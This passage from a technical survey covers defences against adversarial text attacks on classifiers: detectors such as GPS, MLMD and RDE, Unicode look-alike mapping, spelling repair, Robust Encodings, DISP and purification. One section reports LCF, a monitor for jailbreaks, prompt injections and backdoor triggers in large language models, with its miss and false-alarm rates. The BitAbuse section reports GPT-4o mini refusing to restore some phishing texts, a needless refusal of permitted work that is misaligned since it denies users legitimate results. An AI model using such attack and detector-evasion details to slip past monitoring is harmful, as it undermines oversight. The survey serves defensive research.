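A sensitivity of zero means that the vector's direction did not change. GPS arranges the s_k and α_k values in the order of the text and passes them to a small neural network that reads the sequence in both directions. With K = 20, GPS requires 21 forward runs of the model and one backward run to compute the gradients. K = 5 gave over 98% of the performance of K = 50, so six forward runs may be enough.

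In the extended version, Tuck and Verma (2025) illustrate the measure with "The film was severely awful", in which an attack changes "awful" to "terrible". Masking "awful" in the clean sentence gives a sensitivity of 0.014, and masking "terrible" in the altered one gives 0.028. The averages over all their experiments were also 0.014 for clean texts and 0.028 for altered ones.

When GPS masked random words as a control, altered texts were still 1.88 times as sensitive as clean ones, close to the ratio of 1.93 when it selected words by gradient. The instability therefore seems to spread across the whole text, which fits a nearby decision boundary better than dependence on the replaced words alone. Random masking still gave lower detection accuracy than gradients in every setting, such as 77.5% versus 88.7% for TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with news headlines.

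Detection accuracy averaged 88.5% across three datasets, three attacks and two models (RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa). BERT-Attack, which uses a masked language model to choose replacements that fit the context, was the hardest to detect, and accuracy fell to 75.5% for DeBERTa on IMDb. Another detector, which measures how steeply the model's loss can rise near a text, did better on this attack for both film and restaurant reviews.

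A GPS detector can also perform much worse on attacks it wasn't trained on. One trained on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had an F1 of 94.3% on that attack but only 64.9% on BERT-Attack, although training on BERT-Attack and testing on DeepWordBug worked well. GPS also needs access to the model's gradients and a set of labelled attacks, neither of which RS&V requires.

### Refilling words and other variants

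Hiding a word leaves a gap that the classifier rarely saw in training, so part of its reaction may be to the gap. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, fill the gap instead. Their method, MLMD, masks each word in turn, asks a masked language model for the three likeliest replacements, and classifies all the resulting texts. Its suspicion measure is the share of these texts that keep the original label:

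S(x) = (number of refilled texts with the same label as x) / (3n)

Clean texts have values close to 1, and attacked texts tend to have lower ones. On IMDb reviews with BERT as the target, MLMD and WDR detected TextFooler attacks with almost equal accuracy (94.6% and 94.8%). With ALBERT as the target, MLMD reached 96.7% and WDR 87.3%. The refilled words seem to help more with some target models than with others.

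TextDefense, another recent detector, measures how unevenly importance is spread across the words, according to Tuck and Verma. It checks whether a few words dominate and doesn't need to identify which word the attacker changed. Con-Detect also uses each word's contribution to the output, and an operator can add it to a classifier without retraining.

The local outlier factor, a general method for finding unusual points, can replace RDE's normal distribution. It divides the density of clean texts around a new text's nearest neighbours by the density around the new text itself. A ratio near 1 is normal, and a much higher one means the new text has unusually few clean texts close to it. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, which could help if positive reviews of comedies and of documentaries form separate groups. It still needs enough examples of every kind of clean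 text.

### Comparing the detectors

The table's results for each detector come from the study that introduced it. "About" marks false-positive rates calculated from the published scores, assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. A dash means the study reports only a combined score for that setting.

| Detector | Model | Texts | Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Combined score |
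|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 95.2% | 10.5% | F1 92.4% |
| WDR | DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 97.3% | about 9% | F1 94.2% |
| WDR | DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 96.3% | about 20% | F1 88.0% |
| RDE | BERT | IMDb | PWWS | 87.8% | 10% | AUC 0.952 |
| RDE | BERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 96.6% | 10% | AUC 0.977 |
| RDE | BERT | IMDb | BAE | 93.8% | 10% | AUC 0.969 |
| RDE | BERT | SST-2 | TextFooler | 66.1% | 10% | AUC 0.877 |
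| RS&V | BERT | IMDb | PWWS | – | – | F1 95.4% |
| RS&V | BERT | IMDb | TextFooler | – | – | F1 97.2% |
| GPS | RoBERTa | IMDb | TextFooler | – | – | accuracy 91.9% |
| GPS, variant with integrated gradients | RoBERTa | AG News | TextFooler | 92.0% | about 27% | accuracy 82.3% |
| MLMD | BERT | IMDb | TextFooler | – | – | accuracy 94.6% |
| Residue | BERT | IMDb | PWWS | – | – | F1 91% |

WDR and RDE come closest to a fair comparison, since both have results near a 10% false-positive rate on IMDb. They perform about equally against TextFooler, and WDR looks better against PWWS, but they were tested on different target models. Against BAE, WDR has a high detection rate but twice as many false positives as RDE, so those two rows do not show that WDR is better.

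Accuracy, F1 and AUC measure different things, so a score on one cannot be ranked against a score on another. On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean texts passed. An accuracy of 92% could therefore mean 8% false alarms and 8% missed attacks, or 16% false alarms and no missed attacks. F1 ignores the clean texts that a detector correctly passes, and AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds.

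A lead of three or four points between rows of the table means little, because the same method's score can vary by more than that between studies of what appears to be the same test. All the studies in the table except the GPS one used frequency-guided substitution as a baseline, and three applied it to TextFooler attacks on BERT with IMDb reviews. Its F1 was 86.7% in the MLMD study, 87.1% in the RDE study and 93.2% in the RS&V study, a range of more than six points. The attacks also differed in strength. On news headlines, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 18% in Yoo and colleagues' study, but only to 61.3% in the RS&V study.

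The methods differ much more clearly in how much computation they need. For a 200-word review, RDE runs the classifier once, GPS 21 times plus a backward pass, RS&V 26 times and WDR 201 times. MLMD runs it 601 times and also runs the masked language model 200 times. These differences largely determine which methods a busy service can use.

### Attacks that don't stop at the flip

An attacker can keep changing words after the label flips. Yoo and colleagues tested this by making TextFooler continue until the model gave the wrong label a probability over 90%. This moves the text away from the boundary and deeper into the wrong cluster. RDE's AUC on IMDb fell from 0.977 to 0.947 for BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 for RoBERTa.

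The extra changes also made the text easier for other methods to detect. Perplexity's AUC for RoBERTa rose by 6 points to 0.844, and that of frequency-guided substitution rose by 2.5 points to 0.905. The attack needed 786 queries on average instead of 625. Combining RDE with a check on word frequency would therefore make detection harder to evade than using RDE alone, at least with this attack.

Yoo and colleagues did not test WDR this way, but the running review shows how it could fail. Hiding "horrific" lowers the margin for "positive" by 1.17, from 0.85 to −0.32. Suppose the attacker also replaces "nowhere" and raises the margin to 2.20, which is a 90% probability of "positive". If hiding "horrific" still lowers the margin by 1.17, it falls only to 1.03 and the label does not change. If the same holds for the other replacement, hiding one word at a time does not reveal the attack. Mosca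 and colleagues expect detectors like theirs to encourage attacks that don't depend on a few words. RS&V may work better against such attacks because it replaces many words at once.

Failed attacks are another exception. Most studies test detectors only on altered texts that fooled the model, but real attackers will also send many that don't. The model still labels these texts correctly, and some are nearly identical to clean ones. When Yoo and colleagues included them, RDE's AUC dropped sharply for BAE and strict TextFooler, which often fail. Missing a failed attack does little direct harm, but the operator loses evidence that could help identify a persistent attacker.

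### Reading the internal states of large language models

Most of these results come from classifiers with roughly 65 to 185 million parameters. Running a large language model 200 more times for each message would take far more computation, so a method that needs only one run is more attractive. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) introduced one called LCF in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. It targets jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. They did not test it on misspellings or synonym substitutions that change a classifier's label.

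LCF examines the model while it reads the prompt, before it writes the first token of its answer. Let h_ℓ be the internal state at layer ℓ for the last token of the prompt. The change from one layer to the next is

δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ

On clean prompts, these changes follow a regular pattern. LCF learns the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of each component from 200 clean examples, and measures how unusual a new prompt is at that layer:

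s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

It puts the layer scores on a common scale and collects them in a vector v. If v̄ is the mean of v on clean prompts and P is the inverse of its covariance matrix, the final score is a Mahalanobis distance across layers:

D = √((v − v̄)ᵀ P (v − v̄))

This resembles RDE, but LCF uses all the layers, doesn't need the model's predicted label, and doesn't assume that an attack stops at a boundary. To set the threshold, LCF scores each of the 200 clean examples with a version of the final distance fitted to the other 199, then takes the score that 10% of the examples exceed. LCF adds little computation because the model already computes the internal states. On the two models tested for speed, throughput stayed within 0.1% of that of the unmonitored model.

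Min and colleagues tested LCF on four open models released in 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. LCF detected 92–100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character and 65.5–99% of GCG attacks. It flagged every injected text instruction. It detected injected code less reliably when the task itself involved code, with rates from 43% on Llama-3-8B to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of prompts containing backdoor triggers got past LCF. These averages exclude two backdoored models that misbehaved even on clean prompts. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

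The false-positive rates were 12.5–15.7% in the backdoor tests, 13–19% for injections and 13–22% for jailbreaks. They exceeded the intended 10% partly because 200 examples are too few to set the threshold precisely. The clean examples also have to match the model's actual use, since general instructions did not work as a baseline for email or code.

LLMScan, a more compute-intensive detector, makes 65 to 113 passes through the model for each prompt and is trained on labelled attacks. On jailbreaks, its average AUC was 0.16 higher than LCF's on Llama-3-8B but only 0.03 higher on Qwen2.5-14B.

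It is unclear whether LCF would detect a synonym swap such as "horrific" in a film review. A jailbreak or an injected instruction changes what the model is about to do, and that change appears in the state of the last token. Swapping one synonym leaves the task and most of the text unchanged, and honest reviewers use the same word. Testing this would require calibrating LCF on clean reviews, then running it on both altered reviews and honest ones that use the same rare words.

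## Restoring altered characters and spelling

Restoring a misspelled review can give the operator a label for it, which flagging alone does not. An operator can restore only the flagged texts or every text. Spelling attacks are easier to reverse because they leave most of a word's letters in place, as in "terrlble". Correctly spelled substitutes, such as "horrific" for "terrible", need other methods.

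### Text, label and standard form

Restoration can mean recovering the exact original text, recovering the correct label, or producing one standard form for all variants of a word. If an attacker sends "The acting is terrlble and the plot goes nowhere", a corrector that changes "terrlble" to "terrible" recovers both the text and the label. Other methods recover only one of them. In a sample from *adversarial misspellings* on GitHub, "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" becomes "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". The three misspelled words are corrected but the capital "I" is lost, which makes little difference to film-review classification.

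A method could also replace "terrlble" with a neutral word such as "a". This loses the original word, but the model may still label the review "negative" because of "nowhere". In the TextFooler example, the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.58 without "terrible". If the system does nothing, 47 of the review's 48 characters are correct, but the label can still be wrong.

A system can convert words to a standard form instead. For example, it might give "terrible", "terrlble" and "terible" the same code and train the classifier on codes rather than words. Nobody can recover the original spelling from the code, but an attacker gains nothing by switching between these variants. The classifier can still choose the wrong label if the same code also covers a word with a different meaning.

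### The noisy-channel rule

Classic spelling correctors combine a language model with a model of how words get distorted, as Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) explain in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. The idea is that an original word w passes through a noisy channel, such as a careless typist, and the corrector sees only the result o. If the error depends only on the word itself, Bayes' rule gives

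P(w | o, context) = P(w | context) × P(o | w) / P(o | context)

The denominator is the same for every candidate word, so the corrector can ignore it. For each candidate, the corrector multiplies the word's probability in context by the probability of the observed change, then picks the word with the highest product.

Take "a fim with a dull plot", with invented probabilities. The last row covers the possibility that "fim" is what the writer meant.

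| Candidate | Probability in context | Probability of writing "fim" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.02 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 98.4% |
| firm | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0% |
| fin | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% |
| fim | 0.0000001 | 0.98 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% |

"Film", "firm" and "fin" are all one edit away from "fim", so edit distance can't be used to choose between them. "Fin" is the most likely source of the typo based on the keyboard alone, because "n" and "m" are next to each other, but in "we watched a fim last night", the context clearly favours "film". In "a fim with offices in Leeds", it would favour "firm".

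The rule works less well on deliberate misspellings than on accidental ones. An attacker can misspell the surrounding words too, which makes the context less useful. Error probabilities estimated from accidental typos also don't apply to an attacker's edits, which may be chosen because they are rare.

### Look-alike characters

Unicode normalisation removes differences in how computers store the same character. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a program treats the two as different until it normalises them (UnicodeFYI, *Unicode Security Overview*). Normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic "е" into a Latin one. That requires the Unicode Consortium's table of look-alikes, which has about 6,565 entries according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

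The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting deceptive text, includes a table of lookalike characters. A program uses the table to convert two strings to "skeletons" and checks whether they match, as paultendo explains in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. A skeleton is a standard form, not a readable restoration. For instance, the table maps "m" to "rn", so "film" becomes "filrn". MetaCPAN's *Unicode::Security* likens the skeleton to a hash code and says it is not for display or storage. To recover readable text, an operator could look for a dictionary word with the same skeleton.

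The table also differs from NFKC, a common type of normalisation, on 31 characters. For example, the long s of old books, "ſ", looks like an "f" but stands for an "s", so the right replacement depends on whether the program matches characters by appearance or meaning.

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) mapped look-alike characters by comparing pictures of them instead of using a fixed table. They drew each character on a 24-by-24-pixel grid and replaced every non-standard character with the most similar English letter or punctuation mark. In one example, accents lowered an insulting comment's toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11, and the mapping raised it to 3.57, the same score the clean comment received after mapping. With less obvious look-alikes, the mapping raised the score only from 0.82 to 1.69. It also slightly harmed clean text because it altered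 genuine foreign characters.

### Reading the text as an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies letters from a picture, without using their Unicode numbers. A Latin and a Cyrillic "e" look the same in the picture, and a zero-width space doesn't appear at all. In practice, OCR has trouble with characters that resemble English letters but don't look identical to them.

In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested restoration on phishing emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud. They restored the look-alike characters by hand to get the correct answers. They also made an artificial test set by replacing characters in clean sentences from the same source. The table gives the share of words that each method restored correctly and in the right position.

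| Method | Real phishing text | Artificial alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| OCR, one character at a time | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| Spell-checker | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| Character-level BERT, trained for this task | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The look-alike table lacked many of the altered characters. It also gave only one replacement for each character it included, while attackers use the same character for different letters. OCR handled accents poorly and read "started" as "stqrtad" in one example.

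GPT-4o mini refused to restore some of the threatening messages, and refusals made up about 13% of its answers on the combined data. It also made some fluent mistakes, such as "started taking about internet activities" for "started tracking your internet activities". Its score was low partly because the scoring compares words by position, and one missing word shifts all the later ones. On a measure that ignores word order, it scored 0.90 on real emails, slightly higher than the spell-checker's 0.87.

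The character-level BERT had an advantage because it was trained on 60% of the same collection. When Lee and colleagues trained it on only 1%, it still restored 97.0% of words in the real emails but only 53.2% in the artificial ones. Scammers probably reuse the same wording and substitutions, so the 99.8% result is better evidence of how the model handles familiar campaigns than of how it would handle a new attacker.

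### How well people read altered characters

People handle altered text much better than programs do, even without special training. Eger and colleagues asked six native or near-native English speakers to restore altered sentences. For every kind of look-alike, the participants recovered at least 93% of characters on average, even when each character had an 80% chance of being replaced. They found numbers especially difficult. By comparison, programs that label parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal score with half as many replacements.

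Simple accents barely affected people, who copied 75% of the accented sentences perfectly and 72.5% of the unaltered ones. In the unaltered sentences, they sometimes misspelled words or typed the wrong quotation marks. Recovering 93% of characters would still leave about three wrong in the 48-character film review.

### Word recognisers in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues trained a word recogniser on film reviews with random misspellings and used it to correct text before passing it to BERT. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so "terrible" and "terirble" have the same representation. A neural network processes these representations in both directions along the sentence and predicts the intended word at each position.

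The recogniser has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so it needs a rule for words outside it. The researchers tried leaving an unrecognised word unchanged, passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, and replacing it with "a". Their attacker can add, drop, swap or replace a letter inside a word, but can't change the first or last letter or any word shorter than four letters. It tries every permitted edit until the label changes.

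The table shows accuracy on short film reviews from SST-2. The word error rates come from a separate test in which nearly every longer word was misspelled.

| System | Word error rate | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT trained on attacked reviews | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell-checker (After the Deadline) | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
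| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with second model | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second model restores the most words, but replacing unknown words with "a" is best at preventing attacks from changing the classifier's label. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They generate n misspellings of a sentence, count the different outputs the classifier receives, divide by n, and average over sentences. If 100 misspellings of "terrible" lead to 30 different outputs, the sensitivity is 30%, and the attacker has 30 chances to find one that fools BERT. Across all types of edit, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words stayed unchanged, 14.7% with the second model and 11.3% with "a".

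### Robust Encodings

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) group words that typos can turn into one another, give each group one code, and train BERT on the codes instead of trying to recover the original words. Their attacker can make one edit in every word of a sentence, as long as the first and last letters stay in place, so even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions.

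"Film" and "firm" share a typo under these rules, because dropping a letter turns either one into "fim". Replacing a letter can also turn "film" into "firm", which a spell-checker would not flag. The simplest scheme links all pairs of words that share a typo and gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of links. A typo of a known word then always gets the same code as the word itself. However, the chains also merge common words such as "at" and "about", which share no typo.

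A more balanced scheme weighs the stability of the codes against fidelity, which falls when different words share a code:

stability = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|

fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes the attacker can produce from it. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the position for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors in the word's group. The procedure starts with every word in its own group and merges groups as long as Φ rises.

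Suppose the vocabulary contains only "film", with a frequency of 0.8, and "firm", with 0.2. If they have separate codes, the attacker can reach both codes from either word, so stability is −2 and fidelity is 0. If they share a code, stability improves to −1 but fidelity falls to −0.32. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gives

separate: Φ = 0.7 × (−2) = −1.40

merged: Φ = 0.3 × (−0.32) + 0.7 × (−1) ≈ −0.80

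The merged group has the higher Φ, so the words share a code. If γ were 0.8, Φ would be −0.40 for separate codes and −0.46 for a shared one, so the words would keep separate codes. Confusing "film" with "firm" does little harm in film reviews but could matter in business news.

The table shows average accuracy on six GLUE tasks, all with BERT as the classifier.

| System | No attack | Under attack |
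|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Robust Encodings, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Robust Encodings, balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The accuracy figures for Robust Encodings are guaranteed to hold against every permitted misspelling. On SST-2, all the permitted misspellings of a typical sentence produce the same sequence of codes, and most other sentences have only a few possible sequences, so a program can check them all. Jones and colleagues could run only a limited search on the other systems, and a better attack might lower those systems' accuracy further.

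Providing this guarantee lowers accuracy on clean text by ten points. On these averages, plain BERT would make fewer mistakes overall unless attackers had altered more than about 13% of the texts. The drop is larger on RTE, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 59.2% without any attack and to 49.8% in the worst case, about what guessing would achieve. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who makes two edits in one word or changes its first letter.

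### Spelling repair for large language models

Misspellings still affect recent models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested models on questions with random typos in 10% of the words. With neighbouring-key typos, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% in its reasoning mode. Look-alike characters can also mislead current models. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) presents a tool that lets teachers put these characters in homework questions to stop students from getting answers from a chatbot.

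Zhu and colleagues then built a repair system for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It finds suspicious words by their rarity, their low probability in context and the number of tokens they split into, then replaces them with similar words from a vocabulary. On swapped letters, it found the misspelled words fairly reliably, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81. It restored the original word 67–70% of the time, and 22–25% of its repairs were false. The repairs did not significantly improve the models' accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and they significantly reduced it in one. Supplying the exact original tokens instead returned accuracy to normal in all four models.

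A fluent wrong word can do more harm than a misspelling because nothing about it looks unusual. Asking a model to correct its own input can do even more harm. When asked to do this, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote passages so freely that its accuracy on questions about them fell from 73% to 13%. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, made much safer corrections, but they raised accuracy in only one of four tests.

Altered numbers are especially hard to restore. If "$48" becomes "$84" in a mathematics problem, no dictionary or language model can detect the change. Among problems that the models had solved correctly, swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% otherwise.

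### Names, slang, code and other languages

A corrector can easily mistake a rare name for a typo. The noisy-channel rule leaves a name alone only if the language model gives it a reasonable probability, and a word recogniser needs the name in its vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues found that on MRPC, the paraphrase task, replacing unknown words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy from 89% to 84% without any attack, because it removed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged kept accuracy at 89%.

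Replacing slang and deliberate misspellings with standard forms can erase meaning. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) describe stretched words such as "goooood" as markers of sentiment, which a review classifier could use. They also point out that normalisation can remove dialect, and that some words have more than one correct spelling, such as "labor" and "labour". An operator could avoid some of this damage by giving the classifier both the original and the repaired text.

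Large language models often change text that was already correct. To reduce this over-correction, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, generate several corrections with the same model and take a majority vote on each edit. The problem is worse in languages with less training data. *Encode Errors* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was especially prone to over-correction in Romanian. Choosing better examples for the prompt reduced the number of unnecessary edits on one Romanian test from 1,603 to 1,153.

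In program code, a strange spelling may be the correct name of a variable, and changing it in one place can break the program. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) tested a language model on formal specifications, which are code-like descriptions of how a system must behave. When the model was given no examples, nearly one in five of the spelling errors it reported were not errors. The test had only 32 real spelling errors, so the rate is uncertain.

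Look-alike mapping can also damage ordinary text in other alphabets. Every letter in the Russian word "сор" (litter) has a Latin look-alike, so careless mapping turns it into the English word "cop". An operator can reduce such errors by mapping only the words that fail the mixed-script check described earlier.

Korean gives writers many more ways to disguise a word, because each written syllable is a block of separate letters. Hotel guests use this to write reviews that Korean speakers can read but software can't. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) disguised each sentence in two to four ways, including substituting similar sounds or shapes, using foreign scripts and reordering syllables. They scored each restoration from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences it shared with the original. Three native speakers averaged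 82, GPT-4.1 reached 53 with five examples in its prompt, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the task reached 36. On 144 disguised reviews from real websites, the trained Qwen model scored 22.

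## Restoring replaced words

A near-synonym keeps the rough meaning of the word it replaced but not its spelling. If a review reads "The acting is horrific and the plot goes nowhere", the original word may have been "terrible", "awful" or "horrible", or the reviewer may have written "horrific".

### The limit on exact recovery

If an altered text could have come from k equally likely originals, a method that sees only the altered text can recover the right one with probability at most 1/k. Choosing at random doesn't improve the odds. If "horrific" is equally likely to stand for "terrible", "awful" or "horrible", no method can recover the exact review more than one time in three. If the attacker replaced three words and each independently has three equally likely originals, the chance falls to 1 in 27.

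The label can still be recovered, because all three originals are hostile. It may be lost when the possible originals have different labels. For example, "The plot is incredible" could have replaced "The plot is amazing" or "The plot is implausible". If these are equally likely, no method can recover the label more than half the time.

When some original words are more likely than others, the noisy-channel rule from spelling correction gives the best guess of which word was replaced. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to whole texts.

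Suppose a language model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.02 in this position, "awful" 0.01 and "horrible" 0.006, and the attacker is equally likely to turn any of them into "horrific". "Terrible" then has a 56% chance of being the original, and no method can pick the right word more often than that. That figure applies only if someone altered the review. In ordinary traffic, most reviews containing "horrific" are unaltered, so without other evidence it is best to leave the word unchanged.

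### Marking and replacing suspect words

In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) described DISP, which tries to find the altered words and replace only those. They assumed that a word close in meaning to the original is enough for the classifier.

DISP starts with a discriminator, a version of BERT that represents each token as a vector and decides from that vector whether someone altered the token. The researchers trained it on texts that they had altered themselves, with both character and word changes. A second BERT, the embedding estimator, then blanks out each suspect token and reads the two tokens on either side of it. It turns this context into a vector Tᵢ, and a matrix W converts Tᵢ into a predicted word vector:

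eᵢ = Tᵢ W

During training, the estimator learns to bring eᵢ as close as possible to the vector of the original word. To restore a word, DISP searches a table of word vectors for the one nearest to eᵢ and puts the corresponding word into the text. Comparing eᵢ with every vector in the table would be slow, so DISP links similar words in a graph and searches by moving from neighbour to neighbour. The search time grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

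In the film review, the estimator would receive only "acting is ___ and the". Those four words don't show whether the acting was good or bad, so "superb" fits as well as "terrible". By blanking out "horrific", DISP discards the meaning that the attacker had preserved. DISP failed similarly on the review "My reaction in a word: disapponitment". It replaced the last word with "that", and BERT labelled the review positive.

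To test DISP, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each review and kept one that changed BERT's answer. If none did, they kept the one that lowered BERT's confidence most. The table shows BERT's accuracy. A "similar word" is one of the ten words whose vectors are nearest to the original word's.

| Reviews | Alteration | BERT alone | With spell-checker | With DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
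| SST-2 | none | 92.3% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| SST-2 | inserted letter | 65.0% | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| SST-2 | random word | 53.9% | 59.9% | 77.7% |
| SST-2 | similar word | 65.6% | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| IMDb | none | 94.3% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| IMDb | random word | 84.7% | 87.0% | 92.8% |
| IMDb | similar word | 86.2% | 87.5% | 93.5% |

DISP barely affects clean reviews and beats the spell-checker on replaced words. Most of its remaining errors on SST-2 come from the discriminator. When the researchers restored the original word at every position the discriminator marked, accuracy across all the attacks rose only from 80.8% to 84.3%, still eight points below accuracy on clean text.

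The IMDb result is harder to explain because DISP recovered 7.3 of the 8.2 points that BERT had lost, even though the discriminator found only 21% of the similar-word substitutes and about four in five of the words it flagged were unaltered. Restoring the attacked words can't account for most of that recovery. Many altered reviews were probably so close to the decision boundary that changing some other word was enough to correct the classification, though the study doesn't test this.

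These were static attacks, chosen to fool BERT without DISP, and the discriminator had trained on the same kinds of change. Training on attack examples may be avoidable. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found replaced words with an off-the-shelf model that needed no such examples, although it used the model to detect attacks, not to restore the text.

### Repairing a text by changing it again

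If an altered text lies just past the decision boundary, further small changes may restore the correct label, even if no one knows which words the attacker replaced. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a repair method on this idea in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*. They tested it on two older network types, TextCNN and LSTM, and left BERT-style models to future work.

Their system first runs both networks on the text. It flags the text if the two labels differ or if the two sets of probabilities, p and q, are too far apart:

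D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In one example, both networks wrongly called a favourable review negative, one with a probability of 97% and the other with 68%. D was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the system flagged the review even though the networks agreed. This check took 8.2 milliseconds on average for attacks that paraphrase by machine translation, 8.8 for TextBugger and 14.5 for TextFooler. (TextBugger also misspells words, but in these tests it only replaced them with synonyms.)

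The system then produces variants of the flagged text that should have the same meaning. It can swap random words for synonyms, swap the words that contribute most to the networks' disagreement, or translate the text into another language and back. It discards any variant that would itself be flagged and chooses the label by a vote over the rest.

| How the system makes variants | Variants with the correct label | Repair accuracy | Average repair time |
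|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 72% | 53% | 59 seconds |
| Synonyms for the words behind the disagreement | 71% | 54% | 1 second |
| Translation and back | 85% | 77% | 122 seconds |

The number of votes isn't fixed in advance. Suppose z of the first k variants have label c. The system compares how probable this result would be if 64% of all variants had that label with how probable it would be if 96% did:

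R = (0.64^z × 0.36^(k−z)) / (0.96^z × 0.04^(k−z))

The system accepts c when R falls to 0.11 and rejects c when R reaches 9. Each vote for c multiplies R by 0.67, and each vote against multiplies it by 9. Six consecutive votes for c are therefore enough to accept it, but one vote against along the way raises the total number of votes needed to twelve. With much stricter error limits, the system needed 627 variants of the headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking", which an attack had altered in two places, before it accepted "business".

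In Dong and colleagues' results, back-translation repaired 77% of adversarial texts and took two minutes, while the one-second method repaired 54%. They recommend the one-second method for live use but credit it with the 77% figure. For news items that the translation attack had altered to fool TextCNN, the repair accuracy of 70.23% equals 92 of 131 texts, and 131 is 88% of the 149 attacks, which matches the detection rate. This repair accuracy therefore seems to cover only flagged texts. If the other figures were calculated the same way, back-translation recovered the label for about 64% of all attacks.

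A repaired text can differ more from the original than the attacked text does. TextBugger changed "a silly, self-indulgent film about a silly, self-indulgent filmmaker" to "a silly, indulgent film about a silly, indulgent director". The repair changed this to "a silly, sumptuous movie about a silly, indulgent director". The network labelled the repaired text negative again, so the repair counts as a success, even though "sumptuous" is usually praise.

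The main results come from static attacks on one network at a time, which don't account for the detection or repair steps. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) takes the idea further by attacking the flagged text, adding harmless changes that reduce the malicious ones' influence on the classifier. When there are only two labels, any successful flip corrects the label of a text that an attacker altered, but also gives the wrong label to a clean text flagged by mistake.

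### Masking, refilling and averaging

A masked language model can supply the variants instead of a synonym table or a translator. In the method that Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, call purification, the system makes ten copies of the text. In each copy it masks some words at random and inserts extra masks between others, and BERT fills all the gaps. The system then classifies the copies and averages the resulting probabilities:

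S = (1/N) Σ softmax(F(x̂ᵢ))

Here x̂ᵢ is a refilled copy, F is the classifier, softmax converts its scores into probabilities, and N is 10. A single BERT model fills in the words and classifies the text. Li and colleagues trained it on both tasks together and added small perturbations to its word vectors to make it more robust.

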